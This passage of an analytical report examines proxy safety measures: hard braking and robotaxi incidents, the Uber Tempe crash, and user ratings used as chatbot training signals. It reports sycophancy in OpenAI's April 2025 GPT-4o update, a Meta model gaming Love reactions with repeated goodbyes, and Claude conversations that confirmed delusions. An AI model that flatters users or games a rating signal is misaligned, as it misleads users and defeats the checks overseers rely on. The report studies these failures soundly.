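| Coefficient on the log of the braking rate | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 0.27 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Crash rate if hard braking doubles | +17% | +1.4% |
| Crash rate if hard braking rises tenfold | +70% | +5% |
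| Crash rate if the segment has a ramp | +68% | +246% |

With base-10 logarithms, a doubling would go with even smaller increases, of about 7% and 0.6%.

Li and colleagues describe the relationship as strong in both states. It is statistically significant in both, but with this many segments even a tiny effect can be significant. In Virginia, a tenfold increase in hard braking is associated with about the same increase in crashes as the presence of a ramp. In California, the presence of a ramp is far more informative about a segment's crash risk than hard braking is.

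The constant ratio that Guo and colleagues set as the ideal for near-crashes would require a coefficient of 1, and neither state's coefficient is close to that.

The true link could be stronger than these coefficients suggest. One month of braking data is a noisy measure on a quiet road, and noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. The controls also absorb some of the signal, because ramps cause both braking and crashes. But the researchers used the same method in both states, so these problems don't obviously explain an elevenfold difference. The researchers suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits may differ between the states. An agency in a third state would not know which coefficient to expect.

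Li and colleagues also sorted the segments of each road type into ten groups by braking rate. Crash rates generally rose from group to group, which suggests that braking rates can help rank roads roughly by crash risk. However, segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with very little. Many of the segments with none had too few Android Auto drivers to record an event, so a zero often means missing data.

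Arora and Li's main example is a short stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area where traffic merges from Highway 880 onto Highway 101 and other drivers exit within about 100 metres. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways and in the top 1% of all road segments in the state. They present it as a case where braking data identified a dangerous road without a decade of crash reports.

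However, the researchers seem to have chosen this segment because of its crash record, and a road with an extreme crash rate is more likely to show extreme braking. A fairer test would start with the top 1% of segments for braking, about 1,000 in California, and count how many were dangerous. Braking also explains little of the segment's crash rate under California's coefficient. A 70-fold increase in hard braking corresponds to only about 9% more crashes, while the ramp multiplies the crash rate by about 3.5.

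### Braking events per crash

The study's summary table gives an average crash rate and an average hard-braking rate for each type of road. Dividing the hard-braking rate by the crash rate gives the approximate number of hard-braking events per crash.

| Type of road | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| Arterial roads | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| Highways with ordinary junctions | 3,200 | 300 |
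| Controlled-access highways | 600 | 1,400 |

The figure of 300 is suspicious because it depends on a published rate of 0.002 braking events per mile, a tenth of the California rate for the same type of road. If this is a misprint for 0.02, the ratio would be about 3,100, in line with the others. The braking rates are given to only one significant figure, so the 4,000 could be anything from 3,300 to 4,600 and the 600 anything from 500 to 700.

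Even with that uncertainty, a hard-braking event on a California freeway corresponds to several times as many crashes as one on a local street. If a fleet with average California rates moved all its driving from local roads to freeways, its hard braking per mile would fall by 90%, but its crashes per mile would fall by only a third. Treating the drop in hard braking as an equal drop in crashes would repeat the scenario-mix error, with types of road in place of types of conflict.

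Sakhare and colleagues cite an earlier count in 23 Indiana work zones, which found about 147 hard-braking events per crash. Work zones may have more crashes per hard-braking event than the roads Google studied, but the difference could also arise because the data came from different cars and used a different threshold for hard braking.

### Does the braking come first?

Although the paper's title uses the word "leading", the study didn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes, because the braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the preceding years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch limits their findings to things that stay fairly stable, such as road layout and local driving habits. The results show that hard braking can identify roads that have been dangerous for a long time, but not that a rise in braking this month means more crashes next month.

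*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, published in March 2026, avoids the mismatch by using braking and crash data from the same period, the second half of 2024. It covers about 45,000 crashes on New Jersey interstates and uses a low braking threshold of 0.2 g. Each additional braking event on a one-mile segment was associated with about 1% more crashes. Unlike Google's figure, this result compares counts of braking events and crashes, so it depends on how well the model accounts for busy roads having more of both.

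Research in Indiana comes closer to testing whether hard braking precedes crashes. Sakhare and colleagues examined 54 crashes that happened in or behind the queue from an earlier crash. About 7% of the connected cars approaching these queues braked hard before the later crash, compared with about 0.1% at the same place and time in a neighbouring week. But the comparison week had no such queue, and any unexpected queue makes people brake. To learn whether braking predicts the later crash, researchers would have to compare these queues with others that cleared without a second crash.

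Braking data can reveal a change quickly. On one stretch of US Route 30, hard braking jumped in April 2023 while the number of connected cars barely changed. The researchers traced the increase to a new Amazon warehouse beside the road, and traffic lights were later installed there. Crash records might have taken years to show a problem, although the Indiana report doesn't establish that crashes increased.

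Where drivers brake on the approach to a junction also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study in which Hunter and colleagues compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The hard-braking events strongly associated with crashes were those more than 400 feet before the stop line. A driver who brakes hard that far back may have met the end of a queue, while a driver who brakes hard at the line may just be stopping for a red light.

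### From roads to robotaxis

Google's study compares roads, but judging a robotaxi requires comparing drivers on the same roads. Arora and Li state that their results "do not draw conclusions about location-independent driving behavior risk".

Hard braking can also identify risky human drivers, according to Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking*, which describes a study based on more than a million hours of driving from SHRP 2. Hard braking was more useful than rapid starts for finding high-risk drivers, and the best threshold depended on the purpose, such as finding the riskiest 1%. A plausible explanation is that following too closely and looking away from the road lead to both more hard braking and more crashes.

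An automated car may lack that common cause, because its engineers choose how it brakes. Suppose a robotaxi normally stops from 15 m/s by braking at 3.1 m/s², which takes 36 metres. Every such stop counts as a hard-braking event under Google's threshold. If the engineers reduce the braking to 2.9 m/s², the car needs 39 metres and none of the stops count. The fleet's hard-braking rate could fall sharply with almost no change in its crash risk.

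The same deceleration can also mean different things. If a child runs into the road and the car stops in time, the hard braking is a success, and a fleet that did less of this kind of braking would be more dangerous. Sometimes hard braking results from a late reaction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how one of the company's empty robotaxis drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in June 2026, then braked hard and tried to steer away. A car may also brake hard for a danger that doesn't exist.

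Human drivers produce the same mixture. Sudweeks (2015) reports in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* that reviewers in the 100-Car study confirmed 3,675 of the triggers based on forward or backward acceleration and rejected 7,937, about two false alarms for every real event. The threshold was twice as high as Google's. The operator of an automated car could use its sensor records to identify braking for false detections and track it separately from braking that prevented harm.

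### When braking causes the crash

Hard braking by an automated car can itself cause a crash. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two such crashes within four days in April 2024, both in test cars with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly from behind. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

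The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that May and asked Zoox for its hard-braking records. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the company's vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox filed a recall covering 258 vehicles in March 2025, after it had updated their software.

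Zoox told the regulator that it did not consider the two problems defects, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor. It also reported that neither had recurred since 28 April 2024. This is limited evidence that the permanent fixes work, because the period without recurrences began when Zoox had only temporary measures in place. The permanent fixes reached the test cars in July and the driverless cars in November.

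A raw count of hard-braking events gives little information on its own, as a larger case shows. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers 7,632 hard-braking events by the cars of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA counted them "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking" and found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. That is about 763 events per crash, which is close to the ratio for California freeways but measures something different, because Google's ratio uses every reported crash on a road and this one uses only crashes from an investigation of hard braking. Cruise recalled its software and gave NHTSA data showing that hard braking had fallen after the update.

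These cases raise the possibility that automated cars are generally easy to run into. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The study found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle ahead. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, since each crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck. The difference could mean that automated cars rarely run into others, that they brake in ways that get them hit, or both.

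To look for signs of the braking problem, Jang checked how often the automated car was stationary when it was struck. It was stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang saw no evidence in this that abrupt braking was distorting the ratio. The check is weak, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

Rates per mile are more informative, but they exist only for Waymo. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. These reductions imply that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind about once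 for every seven times they are hit, which is close to Jang's ratio. The ratio is lopsided because Waymo's cars seldom hit anyone from behind, not because they are hit unusually often. Needless braking could still be causing some of the remaining crashes.

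## Dangerous driving without hard braking: Austin school buses and the 2018 Tempe crash

A car's records show hard braking or a short time-to-collision when someone reacts to danger or the car comes close to hitting something. A car can drive dangerously without producing either signal. In Austin, Texas, driverless Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses 24 times between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, with no reported injuries. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her, but its software never braked hard.

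### Who saw the school-bus passes

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading, and stay stopped while its signals are on. The signals include flashing red lights and the stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and drivers who passed illegally soon began receiving citations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

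The district reviewed this footage for Waymo's cars only after an incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it, near children getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same before.

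Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists the 19 passes the district had found by 20 November, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's own field monitoring found the first known event, which happened on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing school buses to a software release that had reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting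 for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it out of the way.

The new release may not explain every pass. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine passes since May 2025, and the Austin count starts in August. Any passes before the release probably had another cause.

### Why a smooth pass looks like ordinary driving

In the first event Waymo identified, the car slowed to 5 mph for the bus and then drove on. A car can do this without braking hard. If the bus is stopped in another lane, the car's time-to-collision with it is infinite, because their paths don't meet. Children waiting at the kerb aren't in the car's path either.

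Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step into the road. Suppose a car is passing at 25 mph when a child steps out 10 metres ahead. The time-to-collision drops from infinity to 0.9 seconds, and the car must immediately brake at 6.2 m/s² to stop in time, close to the limit of 6.8 m/s² that Lu and colleagues assumed. If no child steps out, the car's motion data look the same as on any other trip. The law requires drivers to stop because they can't know whether a child will step out.

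In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a stopped vehicle into the path of a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, although no school bus seems to have been involved. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked but still hit her, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents. She was able to walk to the kerb.

Post-encroachment time, the measure for crossing paths, might detect some of the passes. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a car that waited for a student to cross in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. But this measure applies only when a child is crossing at the time.

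A rule violation is a more direct signal. An analyst needs to know only whether the bus's stop arm was out and whether the car went past. Engineers can't lower the number of violations by making the car brake more gently, as they can with hard-braking events. But a simple count gives a slow pass with nobody nearby the same weight as a pass with a student in the road.

Nobody can yet estimate how many passes occur for each injured child, because none of the known passes injured anyone. Twenty-four passes without a collision are too few to be reassuring, since by the rule of three the risk of a collision could still be as high as one in eight per pass.

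### What happened after the software fix

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The district complained that five of the 19 passes came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it and some of the cars may not have had it yet.

Later passes are harder to explain away. One happened on 1 December, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, which is five more passes in about five school weeks. The rate may have fallen from 1.5 a week to about one, but a change this small could easily be due to chance.

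At least one of the later passes involved a human error. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. A software change that kept cars stopped even when they might block a bus would not have prevented the Waymo car's pass.

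The NTSB has since added another illegal school bus pass, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. When the investigation began, Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report was likely to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its earlier investigation with a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA identified came after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

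NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the software fix is weak evidence about whether the fix reduced their rate. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. If NHTSA's count ran until autumn 2026, it covered roughly 35 school weeks after the repair. The weekly rate would then have fallen by about three-quarters if just over half the incidents came after the repair, but more than doubled if nine in ten did. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, NHTSA marks the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Growth in the fleet would complicate the comparison further.

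Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some passes, including the first one Waymo found, don't lead to a citation.

### Waymo's reply and the missing denominator

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused and said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company also said it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

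Encounters with school buses are a tiny part of that overall record, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Waymo's safety chief told Education Week that its cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the figure were 2,000 and there were two illegal passes a week, the cars would be passing illegally about once in a thousand encounters. The true rate could be higher, because passes are counted only if somebody sees them. Los Angeles's school district reported no documented incidents, but this is reassuring only if its buses can record them.

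Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. NewsNation reported that Austin had mailed more than 6,700 citations for this since August 2025, when the district knew of 19 passes by Waymo cars. Waymo's share was about 0.3%. Its cars did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.3% of encounters with stopped buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested the number of stopped school buses each Waymo car had encountered, which would supply Waymo's part of this calculation.

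Testing is a limited substitute. The district and Waymo held a four-hour test with two cars and seven buses, according to School Transportation News, and more violations followed. If a car fails once in a thousand encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 200 test encounters is only 18%.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at a phone.

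The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software did. The last column of the table below shows the constant braking, calculated from the NTSB's speeds, that would have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path | 2.0 m/s² |
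| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path | 2.4 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Stationary or moving along the next lane | 2.7 to 3.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.9 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | 8.4 m/s² |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had designed it to recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. Each new classification also erased the record of her earlier movement, which the software needed to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would, when she was actually walking across the road towards the car's lane.

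A time-to-collision calculated from these predictions would have been infinite until the last second and a half, because until then none of them put her in the car's path. Hard braking would have been no better as a warning. The car that killed her recorded no hard-braking event for almost the whole approach, and a car that recognised her immediately would not have needed to brake hard. When the sensors first detected her, the car could have stopped by braking at 1.8 m/s², well below the 3 m/s² that Google counts as hard braking.

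### A delay meant to prevent false alarms

The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, during which the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard, looked for another path and gave the safety driver time to take over. Uber added the delay because its system raised false alarms, and it feared these would cause violent manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, since needless braking can cause crashes, as it later did with Zoox's cars.

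The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during that second, a deceleration of only 1.2 m/s². By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if doing so would avoid a crash altogether, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The safety driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

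When the delay began, braking could no longer have prevented the collision, but it could have made the impact much less severe. If the car had braked at 6.8 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 19 mph, ignoring the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

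The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its drivers. Uber relied on the driver to make up for what the software could not do, so the distraction and the design choices together caused the death.

Such a delay can mislead fleet managers. Suppose the software calls for emergency braking 1,000 times a month, and 990 of these are false alarms that disappear within a second. With a one-second delay, hard braking falls by at least 99% and passengers get a much smoother ride. But in the ten real emergencies, a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 19 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes only when it can avoid the crash completely, some of those emergencies will involve no hard braking. A manager who tracks hard braking would see a great improvement, just as a chatbot's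 ratings can rise while the chatbot gets worse.

The operator can avoid this by recording every braking command the software generates, including those it holds back, and having people review a sample. The count would then stay at 1,000 after the delay was added, and the reviewers could find the ten real emergencies among them. Recording the commands doesn't protect anyone in the road, though. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while Uber's software was driving.

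### Finding events that motion data miss

Austin's school bus cameras had recorded some Waymo cars passing buses before anyone looked for Waymo's cars in the footage. When people can describe a danger and the evidence already exists, the remedy is to write a rule and search the records with it. For school buses, the rule would find every time a car passed an extended stop arm. An operator can run it on old and new records, and run it again after each software release.

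Outside observers can then show how much the search misses. In an invented example, a school district records 19 passes and an operator's search finds 16, with 12 on both lists. The operator found 12 of the district's 19, or about 63%. If the two lists are independent, the operator's 16 are probably also about 63% of all the passes, which gives a total of about 25. The lists contain 23 different passes, so about two are on neither list. The real number would be higher if the same conditions, such as darkness, caused both the district and the operator to miss passes.

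This kind of search would have missed the failure in Tempe if it had looked for close approaches to pedestrians, because the software recorded a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object but no pedestrian. To find such failures, an operator needs methods that don't depend on the software classifying objects correctly. People can label a random sample of the raw video, or a separate system can analyse the video afterwards. Engineers can stage encounters that the designers may have overlooked, such as a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator can also search for objects whose classification keeps changing as the car approaches, which works even if every classification is wrong.

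For a similar reason, a rule-based search could have missed the Austin pass of 12 January, which the bus's camera recorded. If the search relied on the remote worker's answer, it would have treated the bus's signals as inactive and found no violation.

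## User ratings: the GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

An operator can write a rule for a danger it already knows about, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. To find unexpected failures that its tests missed, a chatbot company can use explicit feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users of ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI can give. But these ratings can also mislead the company. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. People in a small trial had liked the new version, but it proved so sycophantic that OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

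### How ratings weakened the restraint on flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. Engineers first train a model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers set the weight of each signal.

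The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had restrained sycophancy.

A new signal can do this even if the old one doesn't change. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the candid answer. If the ratings signal has a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall when w exceeds one-third. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights or explains what the primary signal measures.

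The evidence that ratings caused the problem is good but not conclusive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes a test in which engineers removed only the ratings signal. The company also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

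### What the checks caught and missed

The update went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |
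| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some experts felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just used in training. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a trial, whether or not its answers are better. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that trial users were also more likely to come back to this version every day. People may come back for flattery as well as for good answers, so this is not clear evidence of quality either.

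The experts' doubts were more informative. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. The company gave more weight to a set of favourable numbers than to these impressions, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

Users began complaining as soon as the update came out. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. This only partly fixed the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic,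 and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of them.

One possible reason the public hated what trial users had liked is that compliments please people at first but grate after a few days. Another is that each trial user saw only their own conversations, whereas people who compared theirs online could see that ChatGPT was calling many of them geniuses.

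OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but didn't say it would stop training on ratings.

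### An alarm and a training target

When a company uses ratings as an alarm, its staff read the answers that users marked down, work out what went wrong and fix it. This helps even if users miss some faults, and a mistaken thumbs-down wastes only a reviewer's time. Users' mistakes do far more damage when the company uses ratings as a training target, because software then adjusts the model towards whatever earns better ratings, and an answer that misleads people into liking it gets the same reward as a good one.

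Training a model on user ratings also makes the ratings a less reliable warning of bad answers. The table below uses invented figures for 100,000 rated answers before and after such training. In this example, users give a thumbs-down to 80% of answers with a visible fault, such as broken code, but to only 10% of answers that mislead them with flattery, the same share as for sound answers.

| | Answers before | Thumbs-down before | Answers after | Thumbs-down after |
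|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Misleading flattery | 5,000 | 500 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Sound | 85,000 | 8,500 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 17,000 | 100,000 | 13,500 |

Thumbs-down ratings fall by 21%, while faulty answers rise by a third, from 15,000 to 20,000. The company has suppressed the signal and made the product worse, much as the drugs in the CAST trial suppressed extra heartbeats and killed patients. A reviewer who read the individual ratings might still notice the change, because flattery now accounts for 11% of the thumbs-downs, up from 3%. But further training would tend to remove only the flattery that users mark down.

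*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that Meta ran on real users. The researchers trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's answers would get a Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. They then applied the model to ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on these reactions. The average predicted score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried it, so the model forecast very well what users would like.

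The researchers then used the predicted score as a training target, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. That version's share of answers containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

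Love reactions did increase as predicted, but they no longer tracked helpfulness as they had before. Han and colleagues had found that the two generally went together, yet helpfulness fell when they trained heavily for Love reactions. Part of that fall may simply be because putting more weight on one goal in training leaves less for the rest. A version with a third of the weight on Love reactions lost only 4% of its helpfulness score and showed no repetitive goodbyes. Its Love reactions rose by about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

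### Who rates, and how often

Few answers get a rating. At Meta, about one message in 1,000 received a Love reaction, mostly in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing. The share of messages with any rating must be higher, since users can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's two accounts of the update contain no comparable figure.

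Even at such a rate, a large service collects many ratings, but their total, like a raw count of classifier flags, provides little information about rare dangers. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, users rate one in 1,000, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. The company gets a million ratings a day, and if users rate dangerous answers as often as others, 100 of those ratings are for dangerous answers. Even if all 100 were thumbs-downs, they would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the thumbs-down rate.

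Raters are also self-selected. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined about 564,000 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025. Four in five had a thumbs-up. The researchers warn that users may be more likely to rate notably good or bad answers, so the rated interactions probably don't represent Claude's ordinary use.

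### What Claude's users approved of

The study mainly aimed to measure what the researchers call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. The researchers couldn't observe users' lives outside the conversations, so they looked for conversations with the potential to disempower.

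The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that grouped and summarised them to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. In a check, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a lenient standard, because two graders choosing at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

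Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgements, where users relied on Claude to tell them what was right, and one in 6,000 for actions, where users handed many of their decisions to it. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

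Sharma and colleagues then applied the same grading to the rated interactions. The risky conversations had more thumbs-ups than average for all three kinds of distortion, so ratings didn't work as an alarm for this kind of harm. The researchers saw the same pattern across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

The result was different when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with such signs had far fewer thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it, ratings stayed above average.

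The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the researchers often recognised a harmful action or judgement by the user's regret, and people who regret taking advice seldom give it a thumbs-up. Even so, the contrast suggests that a rating can reveal this type of harm only after the user has noticed the harm and returned to the conversation. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain.

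The high ratings for risky conversations may also have been partly deserved, because the grading may have counted some helpful answers as risky. In a related test with artificial conversations, a tired user who had not eaten asked the chatbot to decide what they should do next. One answer told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gave much the same advice but ended by leaving the decision to the user. The grading model labelled the first answer as disempowering, though many people would reasonably find it more helpful.

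Sharma and colleagues also tested whether users' tastes carry over into training. Companies often train a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer, and use its scores as a reward. The researchers took one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers didn't much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Training with a preference model doesn't necessarily amplify the bias in raw ratings, but this model did little to correct it.

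Tracking only the thumbs-up share could also have given a false impression of progress. The share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the same data. The researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users, or the users' choice of what to rate had changed.

### How flattery affects the person rating it

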